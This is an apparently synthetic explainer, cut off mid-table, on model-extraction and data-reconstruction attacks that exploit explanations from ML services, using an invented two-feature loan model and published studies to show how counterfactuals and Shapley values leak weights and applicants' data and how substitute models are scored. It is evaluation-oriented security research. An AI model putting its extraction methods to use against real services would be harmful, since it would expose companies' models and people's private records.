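# Model extraction and data reconstruction from explanations: scoring substitute models by agreement and measuring reconstruction accuracy

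## What explanations disclose about models and people

Model extraction and data reconstruction are attacks on machine-learning services. In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to someone else's model and uses the answers to build a copy. In data reconstruction, the attacker uses the answers to work out private facts about a person. Both attacks are easier when the service explains its decisions, because an explanation reveals more about the model, and sometimes about the person who asked, than a yes or no does.

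Companies still have reasons to offer explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, say an explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. European law can also require one. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case over an automated credit check that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied to a person's data (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). But companies often want to keep the model itself secret. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, give three reasons: the model has competitive value, people might game a model they know, and it might leak information about its training data.

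### A loan model with two features

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Take an invented bank whose classifier looks at two features of each applicant, income and savings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

score = 0.8 × income + 0.6 × savings

and approves the loan if the score is 0.7 or more. An applicant with income 0.25 and savings 0.5 scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the bank refuses.

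Every possible applicant is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The points that score exactly 0.7 form a straight line from income 0.125 and savings 1 to income 0.875 and savings 0. This line is the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's decision changes. Here it cuts the square in half. Real boundaries usually bend and are much harder to write down. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained on three facts about law students has 941 weights.

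The bank fitted its weights to the records of past customers whose loans it knew had gone well or badly. These are the training records.

A query is one input that somebody sends to the model to get an answer. It need not describe a real person. On commercial platforms the sender typically pays per query, so attackers try to use few of them. The attacker sees the answers but not the numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The model behind the service is the target model, and the attacker's copy is the substitute model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses these terms. Many papers call the copy a surrogate.

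### Counterfactuals and attributions

A counterfactual is an input close to the one submitted that receives a different decision. In the example of Wachter and colleagues, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have agreed at £45,000. As an optimisation problem, the counterfactual x′ for an applicant x is

x′ = argmin d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where f is the classifier's decision and d measures the distance between two inputs. In practice Wachter and colleagues replace the hard condition with a penalty. They minimise λ(s(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where s is the model's score and y′ the score they want, and they raise λ step by step until the score comes close enough to y′.

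The advice depends on how the distance d is measured. The refused applicant is 0.2 short. If d adds up the changes in the two features (the Manhattan distance), the smallest change is to raise income alone, from 0.25 to 0.5, because income has the larger weight. If d is the straight-line distance, both features change, income to 0.41 and savings to 0.62. Either change puts the applicant exactly on the decision boundary.

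Wachter and colleagues recommend the Manhattan distance, with each feature's change divided by that feature's typical spread, because it tends to change few features and so gives advice people can follow. When they looked for changes that would bring a law student's predicted grade to the average, a squared distance without this scaling moved one student's earlier grade point average from 3.7 to −1.6, an impossible value. With each feature rescaled by its spread, it moved to 3.5 instead.

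An attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the model's score rises as each feature rises. For the loan model, the gradient is 0.8 for income and 0.6 for savings, and it is the same for every applicant because the score is linear.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. To calculate them, one starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how the prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They note that for a linear model with independent features, the value is the weight times the feature's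 difference from its average. If the bank's average applicant has income 0.5 and savings 0.4, the average score is 0.64. The refused applicant's values are then 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.2 for income and 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.4) = +0.06 for savings, which add up to the drop from 0.64 to 0.5.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. LIME generates variations on the applicant, gets the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, that gives the nearest variations the most influence. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

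### What an attacker can take

An attacker may try to copy a model's behaviour by building a substitute that makes the same decisions. The usual measure of success is agreement, the share of inputs in a reference set to which both models give the same label. A substitute can replace a paid service or serve as a first step towards other attacks, as Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) point out in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*.

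Another target is the explained record, the input that an explanation is about. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, start from a customer who is refused a loan and receives a report with the reasons. The company may send such a report to an outside firm that checks the model for bias, and the customer may post it on social media. Even if the report lists only the Shapley values and leaves out the applicant's data, anyone who sees −0.2 for income, and knows that the model's weight for income is 0.8 and the average income is 0.5, can calculate the applicant's income as 0.5 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Real models are seldom this simple, so the result is usually an estimate, and its distance from the true value is the reconstruction error.

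Explanations can also expose the people whose data the bank used to build the model. The closest counterfactual is sometimes an implausible combination of values, and one remedy is to choose the counterfactual from the training data, as *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) does in its version of "plausible" counterfactuals. If the bank did this, the refused applicant would receive the real income and savings of a past customer. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn of this with all example-based explanations. The record would carry no name, but an attacker with some background knowledge may be able to work out whose it is, which *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) calls a linkage attack.

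The applicant in Luo and colleagues' scenario need not have been in the training data, so training the bank's model to retain less about past customers does not protect her. An evaluator who reads that an attack "recovers private records" therefore has to find out whether those are training records or the records being explained.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) systematised work up to August 2026 in *SoK* and found 25 studies in which an attack uses an explanation. Thirteen concern extraction, nine concern membership inference, which asks only whether a given record was in the training data, and four concern inversion, the reconstruction of a record or of a hidden attribute such as race. One study counts under both extraction and membership inference. Counterfactuals appear in eight of the 25, and Shapley values and raw gradients in six each. There is therefore much less evidence on reconstruction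 than on extraction, although the count leaves out linkage attacks on counterfactuals, which Oksuz and colleagues treat as a related problem. The earlier review by Allana and colleagues covered protections as well as attacks, and selected 57 articles from 2019 to 2024.

### Five ways to come by an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues sort the attacks by which of five paths the attacker uses to get an explanation.

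The simplest way for an attacker to obtain explanations is to request them. The attacker submits a real or invented application, and the service returns a counterfactual or an attribution with its decision. Oksuz and colleagues call this path "target-released", and attacks that train a substitute on counterfactuals generally rely on it. The bank controls this path directly because it decides what its explanation service returns and how often.

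An attacker can still derive explanations from predictions after the model's owner stops providing them. The attacker could submit a few hundred invented applicants with income near 0.25 and savings near 0.5 and run LIME on the model's predictions, or train a substitute model and compute its gradients. In one set of experiments on image classifiers, explanations derived this way kept part of the advantage that the provided explanations had given.

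An attacker can also learn a person's data from an explanation report issued to that person, which Oksuz and colleagues call secondary disclosure. In the attack of Luo and colleagues, the attacker first sends made-up queries and learns from the answers how inputs relate to Shapley values. He then obtains a customer's report, through sharing or theft, and uses what he learned to estimate the customer's data. A cap on queries may slow the first step, but the customer's exposure depends mainly on who can access the report, so the bank has to store and share it as carefully as the application form.

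Insiders with privileged access, such as developers or auditors, see quantities that customers never see. One of the membership attacks uses a measure of how strongly a training record influences the trained model, and computing it requires access to the model and its training. That attack is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

Finally, a company may publish an explanation of the whole model, such as a short decision tree that approximates the complicated model for all applicants. Anyone can then study the tree for as long as they like, and no limit on queries applies.

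### Why "black-box" does not describe an attacker

Security papers usually sort attackers into two classes. Zhao and colleagues define a black-box attack as one made without knowledge of the target's internal structure, and a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of it. This division is too coarse for services that explain their decisions. The five interfaces below are all black-box by that definition, but each could return something different for the same query about the refused applicant.

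| The service returns | For income 0.25, savings 0.5 | What the attacker learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | refused | one point on the refused side of the boundary |
| Score | 0.5 | one equation that the weights must satisfy |
| Counterfactual (Manhattan distance) | income 0.5, savings 0.5 | one point on the boundary itself |
| Shapley values | −0.2 and +0.06 | each weight times a distance from the average |
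| Gradient | 0.8 and 0.6 | both weights |

The last row shows Milli and colleagues' starting observation that a linear model's gradient at any input equals the model's weights. The bank never publishes its weights, but every answer contains them, so the attacker only has to find the threshold of 0.7. Calling this attacker white-box would also be wrong, because he can get the parameters only through the service.

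Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by six items: its goal, what the attacker knows about the model, what the service returns as a prediction, how the attacker gets the explanation, what other data the attacker has, and how many queries the attacker may send and whether they can be adapted along the way. The attacker's data can matter a great deal, so Aïvodji and colleagues ran their extraction attack for an attacker who knows the distribution of the training data, one who knows only the distribution of each feature separately, and one who knows neither.

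A description should also name three parties: the person who sends the queries, the person whose record the explanation is about, and the attacker. An attacker who asks about his own invented applicants fills all three roles, but when a report is leaked, more than one person is involved. Some attackers send no queries. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) carried out membership inference using only a set of counterfactuals, whereas earlier such attacks usually had to query the model.

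### Explanation gain

An attack that uses explanations and succeeds may owe its success to something else. The quantity that isolates their contribution is the explanation gain, which Oksuz and colleagues define as

gain = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the score of the attack A, such as the substitute's agreement with the original model. The service returns a prediction o and an explanation e, K is the attacker's background knowledge, and Q is the query budget. The two terms differ only in whether the attacker has e. For a measure where lower is better, such as reconstruction error, the order of subtraction is reversed. One can also fix the level of agreement and count how many fewer queries the attacker needs with explanations.

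The loan model shows why the second term is needed. Suppose an attack with counterfactuals produces a substitute that agrees with the bank on 94% of applicants drawn uniformly from the square. Someone who sends no queries could guess that the bank approves everyone whose income and savings add up to at least 1. The line for this guess crosses the bank's in the middle of the square, and the two slivers between the lines, where the decisions differ, cover one sixteenth of the area. The guess therefore agrees with the bank on 93.75% of applicants. The same attack without counterfactuals, trained on the labels of the same queries, ought to do at least as well as the guess, so the counterfactuals can have added very little. Reconstruction accuracy has the same problem. If most applicants have savings near 0.4, answering 0.4 every time gives a small average error without using any report.

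Published comparisons often fail to isolate the effect of explanations as the formula requires. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies change the query strategy, the optimiser or the substitute's architecture when they add the explanation. Their clearest example is a 2024 membership attack by Liu and colleagues, which beat older attacks by a wide margin. A version without explanations also improved substantially on the older attacks, so part of the margin came from a new procedure that uses many queries. Yan and colleagues came closer to the formula in 2022 by training substitutes for image classifiers with and without the target's attributions in the same design. Attributions raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

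## Scoring a substitute model by its agreement with the target

For a target f, a substitute h and a reference set of n inputs x₁ to xₙ, the formula for agreement is

agreement = (1/n) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[·] is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, use this formula and the name agreement. Aïvodji and colleagues had published the same formula two years earlier under the name fidelity, which many security papers use.

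Some researchers call agreement with the target "accuracy", which elsewhere means the share of true outcomes that a model gets right, such as whether a borrower repaid. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) subtract the rate of disagreement from 1 and call the result "extraction accuracy". Zhao and colleagues use the same phrase for how well a copy mimics the target's predictions. Readers therefore have to check whether a reported accuracy compares the substitute with the target or with the true outcomes.

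### Agreement and accuracy

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If two models choose between two labels and are each right on 85% of inputs, they disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, because when both are wrong they give the same label. If their errors never fall on the same input, they disagree on 15% + 15% = 30% of inputs and agree on 70%. If their errors fall on exactly the same inputs, they agree on 100%. In general, if both are wrong on a share w of inputs, they agree on 70% + 2w. With independent errors, w is 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% and the models agree on 74.5%.

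*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) adds a measure called joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models classify correctly. In this example it is 70% + w. With two labels, agreement minus joint accuracy is the share of inputs that both models misclassify.

A substitute can repeat most of its target's errors. Aïvodji and colleagues attacked a model that predicts whether a criminal defendant in Florida will reoffend within two years, using the public COMPAS dataset. The target was right on 66.3% of the test records. After 1,000 queries, the substitute was right on 67.0% and agreed with the target on 92.9%. Because each prediction is yes or no, exactly one model was right on each of the remaining 7.1%. These figures imply that the substitute alone was right on about 3.9% of records and the target alone on about 3.2%. The target was wrong on 33.7% of records, and the substitute made the same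 mistake on nearly 30%, or almost nine in ten of the target's errors.

Whether an attacker wants those errors depends on the purpose of the copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief who wants to run a rival service needs accuracy and would rather correct the target's mistakes than copy them. An attacker on reconnaissance is preparing further attacks, such as finding inputs that fool the target. Inputs that fool the copy are more likely to fool the target too if both make the same mistakes. The two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a substitute may predict the true labels better than the target does and still match it poorly.

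### Correcting for the majority decision

Suppose a bank's model approves 200 of 1,000 applicants. A substitute model that refuses everyone matches it on the other 800, so it scores 80% agreement without querying the bank's model. An attacker's substitute that matches the bank's model on 140 approvals and 760 refusals scores 90%.

| | Substitute approves | Substitute refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
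| Bank approves | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Bank refuses | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Its agreement is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. That is only ten points better than refusing everyone.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists developed to compare two human raters, corrects for the matches one would expect by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two models would reach if each kept its overall approval rate but decided independently of the other. Here both would approve 0.2 × 0.18 = 3.6% of applicants and both would refuse 0.8 × 0.82 = 65.6%, for a total of 69.2%. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.675. A substitute that refuses everyone has a kappa of 0.

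A simpler correction is class-balanced agreement, the average of the agreement on each of the target's labels. The substitute matches 70% of the bank's approvals and 95% of its refusals, so it scores 82.5%. A substitute that refused everyone would score 50%. If the share of approvals changes and the two rates do not, balanced agreement stays the same but kappa changes a great deal. For example, if the bank approved only 20 of the 1,000 applicants and the substitute matched 70% of approvals and 95% of refusals, plain agreement would rise to 94.5% while kappa would fall to about 0.32. The table itself is the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate any of these figures from it.

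Researchers can also balance the classes before scoring. Wang and colleagues used a credit dataset of 150,000 people, 10,026 of them labeled "bad". They kept all of these and the first 10,026 "good" records. Calling everyone "good" would match 93% of the labels in the full dataset but only half in the balanced one. Balancing makes it harder to get a high score by giving everyone the same label, but the score no longer estimates how often the copy would match the service on its ordinary applicants.

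The 90% is also an estimate, because another 1,000 applicants would give a slightly different number. If the applicants are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.9 points either way. For the 70% figure, which comes from only 200 approvals, the interval extends 6.4 points either way. Test sets can be even smaller. One public dataset that *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses to study the extraction of decision trees has 395 student records. The paper sets aside 20% of them, or 79 records, as a test set, so one changed decision moves agreement by 1.3 points.

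### The choice of reference set

Most studies score agreement on real records that neither the target nor the substitute has seen. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as an expected value over the population the data come from, and estimates it on test records that overlap with neither the attacker's starting inputs nor the queries. The test records must be separate because a substitute usually fits the answers it trained on, so its score on those would be too high.

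The alternative is to draw points uniformly from the whole input space. Agreement on these points estimates the fraction of the space on which the two models match. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement on both test records and uniform points in 2016, and found that 10,000 uniform points gave stable results. One of their copies, a small neural network, matched its target on 98.17% of test records and 94.32% of uniform points, so it disagreed about three times as often on the uniform points.

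The uniform score is sometimes higher than the test score. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, scored the same substitutes on test records and on uniform points. With an older attack on Adult Income, a dataset of US census records, average agreement was 91% on test records and 84% on uniform points. With the same attack on records of credit card customers, it was 89% on test records and 95% on uniform points.

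The choice of points used to measure agreement can change which attack looks better. In one of their comparisons, the service used a generator designed to produce realistic counterfactuals, and each attack had 200 queries. Their new attack had higher agreement than the older one on test records (82% to 78%) but lower agreement on uniform points (78% to 85%).

The loan model in the previous section shows how this happens. The guess that income and savings must add up to at least 1 matched the bank on 93.75% of uniform points. Suppose that many real applicants have an income near 0.8 and savings near 0.15. The bank approves them because their score of 0.73 is above its threshold of 0.7, but the guess predicts a refusal because the sum is only 0.95. The guess would therefore match the bank much less often on held-out records.

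Held-out records can miss rules that rarely apply. Suppose the bank's model is a decision tree with a branch that refuses anyone with income above 0.95 and savings below 0.05, as a check against forged applications. If none of the 1,000 held-out applicants is in that corner, a substitute can lack the branch and its agreement score does not drop. The corner covers 0.25% of the square, so 10,000 uniform points would include about 25 from it. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues prefer uniform points when a study claims to have recovered the whole function. Khouna and colleagues scored their copies on both 3,000 uniform points and a test set, and found the same trends.

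Uniform points can also miss small branches, especially when there are many features. A branch that depends on five features and covers a tenth of the range of each takes up 1/100,000 of the space, and 10,000 uniform points would miss it about 90% of the time. Many of the points also describe people who could not exist, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. In census data most people report no capital gains, but a uniform draw between zero and the largest recorded gain gives nearly everyone a large one. Much of the score therefore comes from inputs that the service will never receive.

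An attacker doing reconnaissance may care about neither set. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity over any input distribution the attacker chooses, and mention slightly altered data as the natural choice for an attacker who wants to fool the target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) describes a separate measure, transferability, for such inputs.

### Why a sample cannot show functional equivalence

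Two models are functionally equivalent if they agree on every possible input. *I Stolenly Swear* notes that researchers measure progress towards this goal with fidelity, the same metric they use for agreement on ordinary data. But a perfect score on a sample only limits how much disagreement is likely to remain. If two models match on all 3,000 points sampled uniformly from the input space, one can say with 95% confidence that they differ on less than about 0.1% of that space, which can still contain many small branches. A larger difference would have shown up in at least 95% of such samples.

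Jagielski and colleagues show how small the difference can be by constructing networks that return a non-zero value on at most a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the input space, where p is the number of values each feature can take and k grows with the width of the network. With 256 values per feature, as in an ordinary digital image, and k = 4, that is at most one input in 4.3 billion. In the worst case, an attacker needs about pᵏ queries to find such an input. They also prove that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard even for someone who has the weights of both, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

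A claim of equivalence therefore needs an argument about the structure of the models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) estimates the error from a billion inputs and, for the networks where the method works, also calculates a limit on it by comparing the weights of the copy with those of the original. The attack by Khouna and colleagues comes with a proof of equivalence for decision trees. Tramèr and colleagues report that their copies matched commercial services on 100% of tested inputs, which does not establish that they match on all inputs.

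### Agreement as the number of queries grows

An agreement score means little without the number of queries used to reach it. Wang and colleagues therefore plot agreement against the number of queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend this for all attacks that train a substitute, and call the plot an anytime fidelity curve. A model's owner can use it to see how closely an attacker's substitute would agree with the model if the attacker stopped after any given number of queries.

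The table shows Aïvodji and colleagues' results on Adult Income. It gives the average percentage agreement between the target and substitutes trained on counterfactuals, for attackers who know different amounts about the training data.

| The attacker knows | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the distribution of the data | 89.0 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| the distribution of each feature separately | 86.2 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
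| neither | 82.3 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 85.1 |

In the last column, the best-informed attacker is only 1.2 points ahead of the next, but he reaches 93% with about 500 queries, while the other needs about 1,000. Comparing query counts at a fixed level of agreement often shows such differences more clearly, since the curves flatten as they approach 100%. Wang and colleagues found that the gaps between all the attacks they tested shrank as the number of queries grew, so a comparison at one large budget can make a good attack and a poor one look alike. The third attacker never reaches 93% within the budgets tested, and such a result should be reported as it is, without extrapolation.

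Zhao and colleagues also list extraction efficiency, which relates the score to the total number of queries. Simply dividing the score by the number of queries would be misleading. The first attacker would be nine times more efficient with 100 queries than with 1,000, and a substitute that refuses everyone, which takes no queries to build, would be infinitely efficient.

Each point on a curve should be an average over repeated runs, because the result depends on which inputs the attacker sends and on the substitute's random starting weights. Wang and colleagues ran each attack 100 times at every query size and plotted the standard deviation under the average. Aïvodji and colleagues averaged over 10 runs, and Khouna and colleagues over five.

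The spread in agreement across runs can matter more than the average. In one of Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments on credit card customers, agreement on uniform points averaged 95% with a spread of 11.8 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, some must have ended far below the average. Repeated runs do not remove the sampling error of the reference set, because when a hundred substitutes are scored on the same 1,000 applicants, anything unusual about those applicants can affect all the scores.

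Attackers may also pick their best run. To simulate an attacker who does not know the target's architecture, Aïvodji and colleagues trained substitutes with five different architectures and kept the one with the highest agreement. With 1,000 queries on Adult Income, this attacker scored 94.65%, slightly more than the 94.22% of an attacker who knew the architecture. Taking the best of five may explain the difference, especially if the same records were used to choose the substitute and to score it. An evaluator can get 1,000 labels for that choice from her own model, but a real attacker would have to query the target for them, using as many queries as the whole attack.

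### What counts as one query

Query counts are comparable only if researchers count the same thing. In Aïvodji and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends each input to both the prediction service and the explanation service, so 1,000 "queries" are 2,000 requests. They also tested a service that returned three, five or seven counterfactuals at a time, and agreement rose with the number returned. With seven, each input gives the attacker eight labelled points to train on, compared with one for an attacker without explanations.

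Wang and colleagues request a counterfactual for a starting input and then a counterfactual for that counterfactual. This takes two explanation requests per starting point, so a curve plotted against starting points rather than requests would make the attack appear to need half as many requests as it does.

With one-sided counterfactuals, the number of counterfactuals an attacker receives also depends on how often the target refuses. Dissanayake and Dutta's attacker asks for a label and then, if the answer is a refusal, for a counterfactual. If the target refuses half the inputs, 400 starting points produce 400 labels and 200 counterfactuals in 600 requests. If the target approves nearly everyone, the same 400 produce far fewer counterfactuals.

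Some explanations also require many evaluations of the target per request. If LIME runs the target on 1,000 variations of the input, one request leads to 1,000 evaluations. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they report requests or evaluations. The number of requests is the relevant count for an attacker who receives the explanation from the service, but an attacker who computes LIME himself from the service's predictions has to send all 1,000 variations as requests.

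Such comparisons are easier to judge with a rough estimate of how many labels one counterfactual replaces. Magara and colleagues include a search that needs no explanations. It takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. Each label halves the remaining distance, so ten labels locate a crossing of the decision boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. A counterfactual gives a point close to the boundary in one request, and that point is usually also near the original input.

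Price did little to limit model extraction even in 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues found that Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. Keeping the number of queries low matters more for avoiding attention than for saving money. Wang and colleagues assume that a provider watches for abnormal traffic.

### Copies that agree equally well can still differ

Two substitutes that each agree with the target on 90% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 20%. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, tested how much this matters in practice. They trained neural networks on three prediction tasks from US census data: whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, or has stayed in the same home for a year. They copied each network with two standard attacks that use predictions but not explanations. Then they made 5,000 variants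 of each copy at each of ten settings by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of the network's units.

The variants kept high agreement with the target. With one attack it stayed above 91% on all three tasks. With the other it stayed above 94% for employment and moving, and mostly above 85% for income. Baltz and colleagues then calculated two further measures:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of people for whom any single variant decides differently from the copy it came from. With at most 3% of units switched off, it was 8% to 10% for income, about 4% to 5% for employment and close to zero for moving.
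- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one variant decides differently. It ranged from 20% to 100% across the experiments.

The ambiguity figures are larger but harder to interpret, because they depend on the number of variants generated. If each of 5,000 variants changed a random 0.1% of decisions, more than 99% of people would have their decision changed by at least one variant. This may be why ambiguity for moving reached 100% while discrepancy was almost zero. An attacker uses one copy, so discrepancy is the better guide to how that copy behaves. The income result supports Baltz and colleagues' main argument that a copy with high agreement may still decide differently for many individuals. They used no explanations, so the effect could be larger or smaller for substitutes trained on counterfactuals.

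Disagreements can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B, and that the bank approves 20% of each group, or 160 and 40 people. The substitute with 90% agreement wrongly refuses 60 people and wrongly approves 40. If the 60 include all 40 approved applicants from group B, and the 40 wrongly approved are all from group A, the substitute approves 22.5% of group A and nobody in group B. Baltz and colleagues measured gaps of this kind between white and Black people in the census data, and found that these gaps also varied among variants with similar agreement.

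Agreement on labels also ignores how confident each model is. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity with a general similarity function and treat matching labels as one option. Tramèr and colleagues also compared class probabilities, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If a target gives an applicant a 49% chance of repaying and the substitute gives 10%, both models reject the application, but the distance is 0.39. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) reports fidelity alongside a measure of how much the output probabilities differ. These probabilities matter to an attacker who wants to use the substitute for membership inference, because many such attacks rely on the model's confidence.

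A substitute can also make the same decisions as the target for different reasons. Oksuz and colleagues found a few studies that compare the two models' explanations, for example by the average squared difference between attributions or by whether both rank the features in the same order. Such a comparison can reveal errors that agreement misses. In the loan example, the refused applicant has income 0.25 and savings 0.5. If income and savings had to add up to 1, as the guess assumes, raising savings to 0.75 would be enough. But the bank would then give a score of 0.65 and refuse again. The guess has high agreement on uniform points, but it gives this applicant the wrong advice.

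### Checking a reported figure

- Find out whether the substitute was compared with the target's labels or with true outcomes.
- Look for the share of the target's most common decision. If the study does not give agreement separately for each decision, or a table from which to calculate it, a high figure may mean little.
- Check the size and source of the reference set, and whether it overlaps with the attacker's queries. On 1,000 inputs, a difference of one or two points between studies may be chance.
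- If the study claims equivalence, look for a proof. A score of 100% on a sample is not one.
- Read the score together with the number of requests, and count the labels and counterfactuals that each request returned.
- Check the number of runs and their spread, and whether the researchers chose the best substitute on the same data they used to score it.
- Look for the same attack without explanations at the same budget, since only that comparison gives the explanation gain.
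- Consider what the attacker wants the copy for. Someone who needs its scores or its advice to applicants needs more than matching labels.

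## Training a substitute on counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives the attacker a point close to the target's decision boundary, on the opposite side from the input she sent. To build a substitute from such points, she must choose which points to train on and how closely the substitute must fit each one. Researchers have published four main methods, and the later three all try to correct the same error in the first.

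### Counterfactuals as ordinary labelled points

Aïvodji and colleagues published the earliest attack of this kind in 2020. The attacker sends an input, receives a label and a counterfactual, and trains on both points as ordinary examples. The loan applicant with income 0.25 and savings 0.5 gives her one example of a refusal, and the counterfactual with income 0.41 and savings 0.62 gives her one example of an approval. The training set therefore contains equal numbers of refusals and approvals, even if the bank refuses nearly everyone.

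They tested the attack on Adult Income, COMPAS and about 30,000 records of credit card customers in Taiwan. They trained the target, a small neural network, on two thirds of each dataset and split the rest evenly between the attacker's pool of inputs and a held-out test set. The service generated its counterfactuals with DiCE, a tool that can return several different counterfactuals for one input.

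With 1,000 queries, the substitutes reached 94% agreement on Adult Income, 93% on COMPAS and 98% on the credit card records. Aïvodji and colleagues also trained substitutes on labels alone, using the attacker's whole pool. On Adult Income, 8,059 labels gave 81.28% agreement, so counterfactuals appeared to give much higher agreement with about an eighth of the inputs.

That baseline probably gave everyone the same answer. It predicted people's true income class correctly 76.06% of the time. In the 32,561 Adult Income records for which Dissanayake and Dutta give class counts, 75.9% of people earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always answered "no more than $50,000" would be right about as often. On the credit card records, the baseline was right 77.86% of the time, and 77.88% of customers did not default. On both datasets, the baseline's figures are also the same to two decimal places whether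 the attacker knows the target's architecture or picks the best of five others. Different networks would be unlikely to match so exactly unless they all gave everyone the same answer. The penalty on large weights during training may be the cause, since it can reduce a network to a constant answer when one label dominates.

If always giving the target's most common answer on Adult Income yields 81.28% agreement, an attacker can gain at most 18.72 points over that baseline. With 1,000 queries, an attacker who knows the data distribution gains 69% of those points, and one who knows only each feature's distribution gains 62%. An attacker who knows neither and draws inputs uniformly gains 13% to 24%, depending on the set-up. Aïvodji and colleagues write that even this last attacker beats a traditional attack that uses eight times as many labels, but the attacker's agreement is only 2 to 5 points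 above the baseline.

COMPAS allows a better comparison because the baseline's agreement varied with its architecture, so it had learned something. Trained on 1,192 labels, the baseline reached 71.4% agreement when it used the target's architecture and 85.0% when it used the best of five others. The corresponding attacks with counterfactuals reached 92.9% and 92.4%. Counterfactuals added about 7 points over the stronger baseline, but this estimate is rough because 1,000 queries in this attack mean 2,000 requests.

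Part of such a gain may come from balancing the labels, which an attacker can also do without counterfactuals by giving more weight to the rarer label. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on credit records with five times as many "good" applicants as "bad" ones. Attacks that used only labels varied more from run to run than they did on balanced data. Attacks that used counterfactuals were more stable, which the researchers attributed to the balanced training set.

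### Boundary shift

Wang and colleagues also found that training a substitute on both queries and their counterfactuals can misplace its decision boundary, a problem called boundary shift. A classifier tends to place its boundary about midway between the nearest examples of the two labels. A counterfactual lies next to the target's boundary, but the input it explains may lie far away, in which case the midpoint between them is on the input's side of the target's boundary.

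In the loan example, suppose the attacker has only the refused applicant and her counterfactual. The bank's formula scores them 0.5 and 0.7, so a substitute with its threshold halfway between approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. Applicants who score between 0.6 and 0.7 take up one eighth of the square, and the substitute wrongly approves all of them. It agrees with the bank on 87.5% of uniformly sampled points, less than the 93.75% for the guess that used no queries.

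The size of the shift depends on which applicant the attacker submitted. An applicant with income 0.05 and savings 0.1 scores only 0.1, which puts the substitute's boundary at 0.4 and lowers agreement to 67%. Substitutes trained on a few such pairs therefore differ a lot from one run to the next. With more queries, some inputs land close to the boundary by chance, and the shift shrinks.

If the service also explains approvals, the errors partly cancel. An approved applicant who scores 0.9 has a counterfactual near 0.7, and that pair moves the substitute's boundary up to 0.8. If the service explains only refusals, the errors all lead the substitute to approve too many people. On HELOC, a dataset of about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit, Dissanayake and Dutta found that a substitute trained this way gave scores above 0.5 to many applicants whom the target refused.

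One-sided counterfactuals are also more realistic, since approved applicants rarely ask what changes would have led to a refusal. The table shows how the four recipes use counterfactuals.

| Recipe | What the attacker trains on | How training treats a counterfactual | Does it need counterfactuals for approved inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
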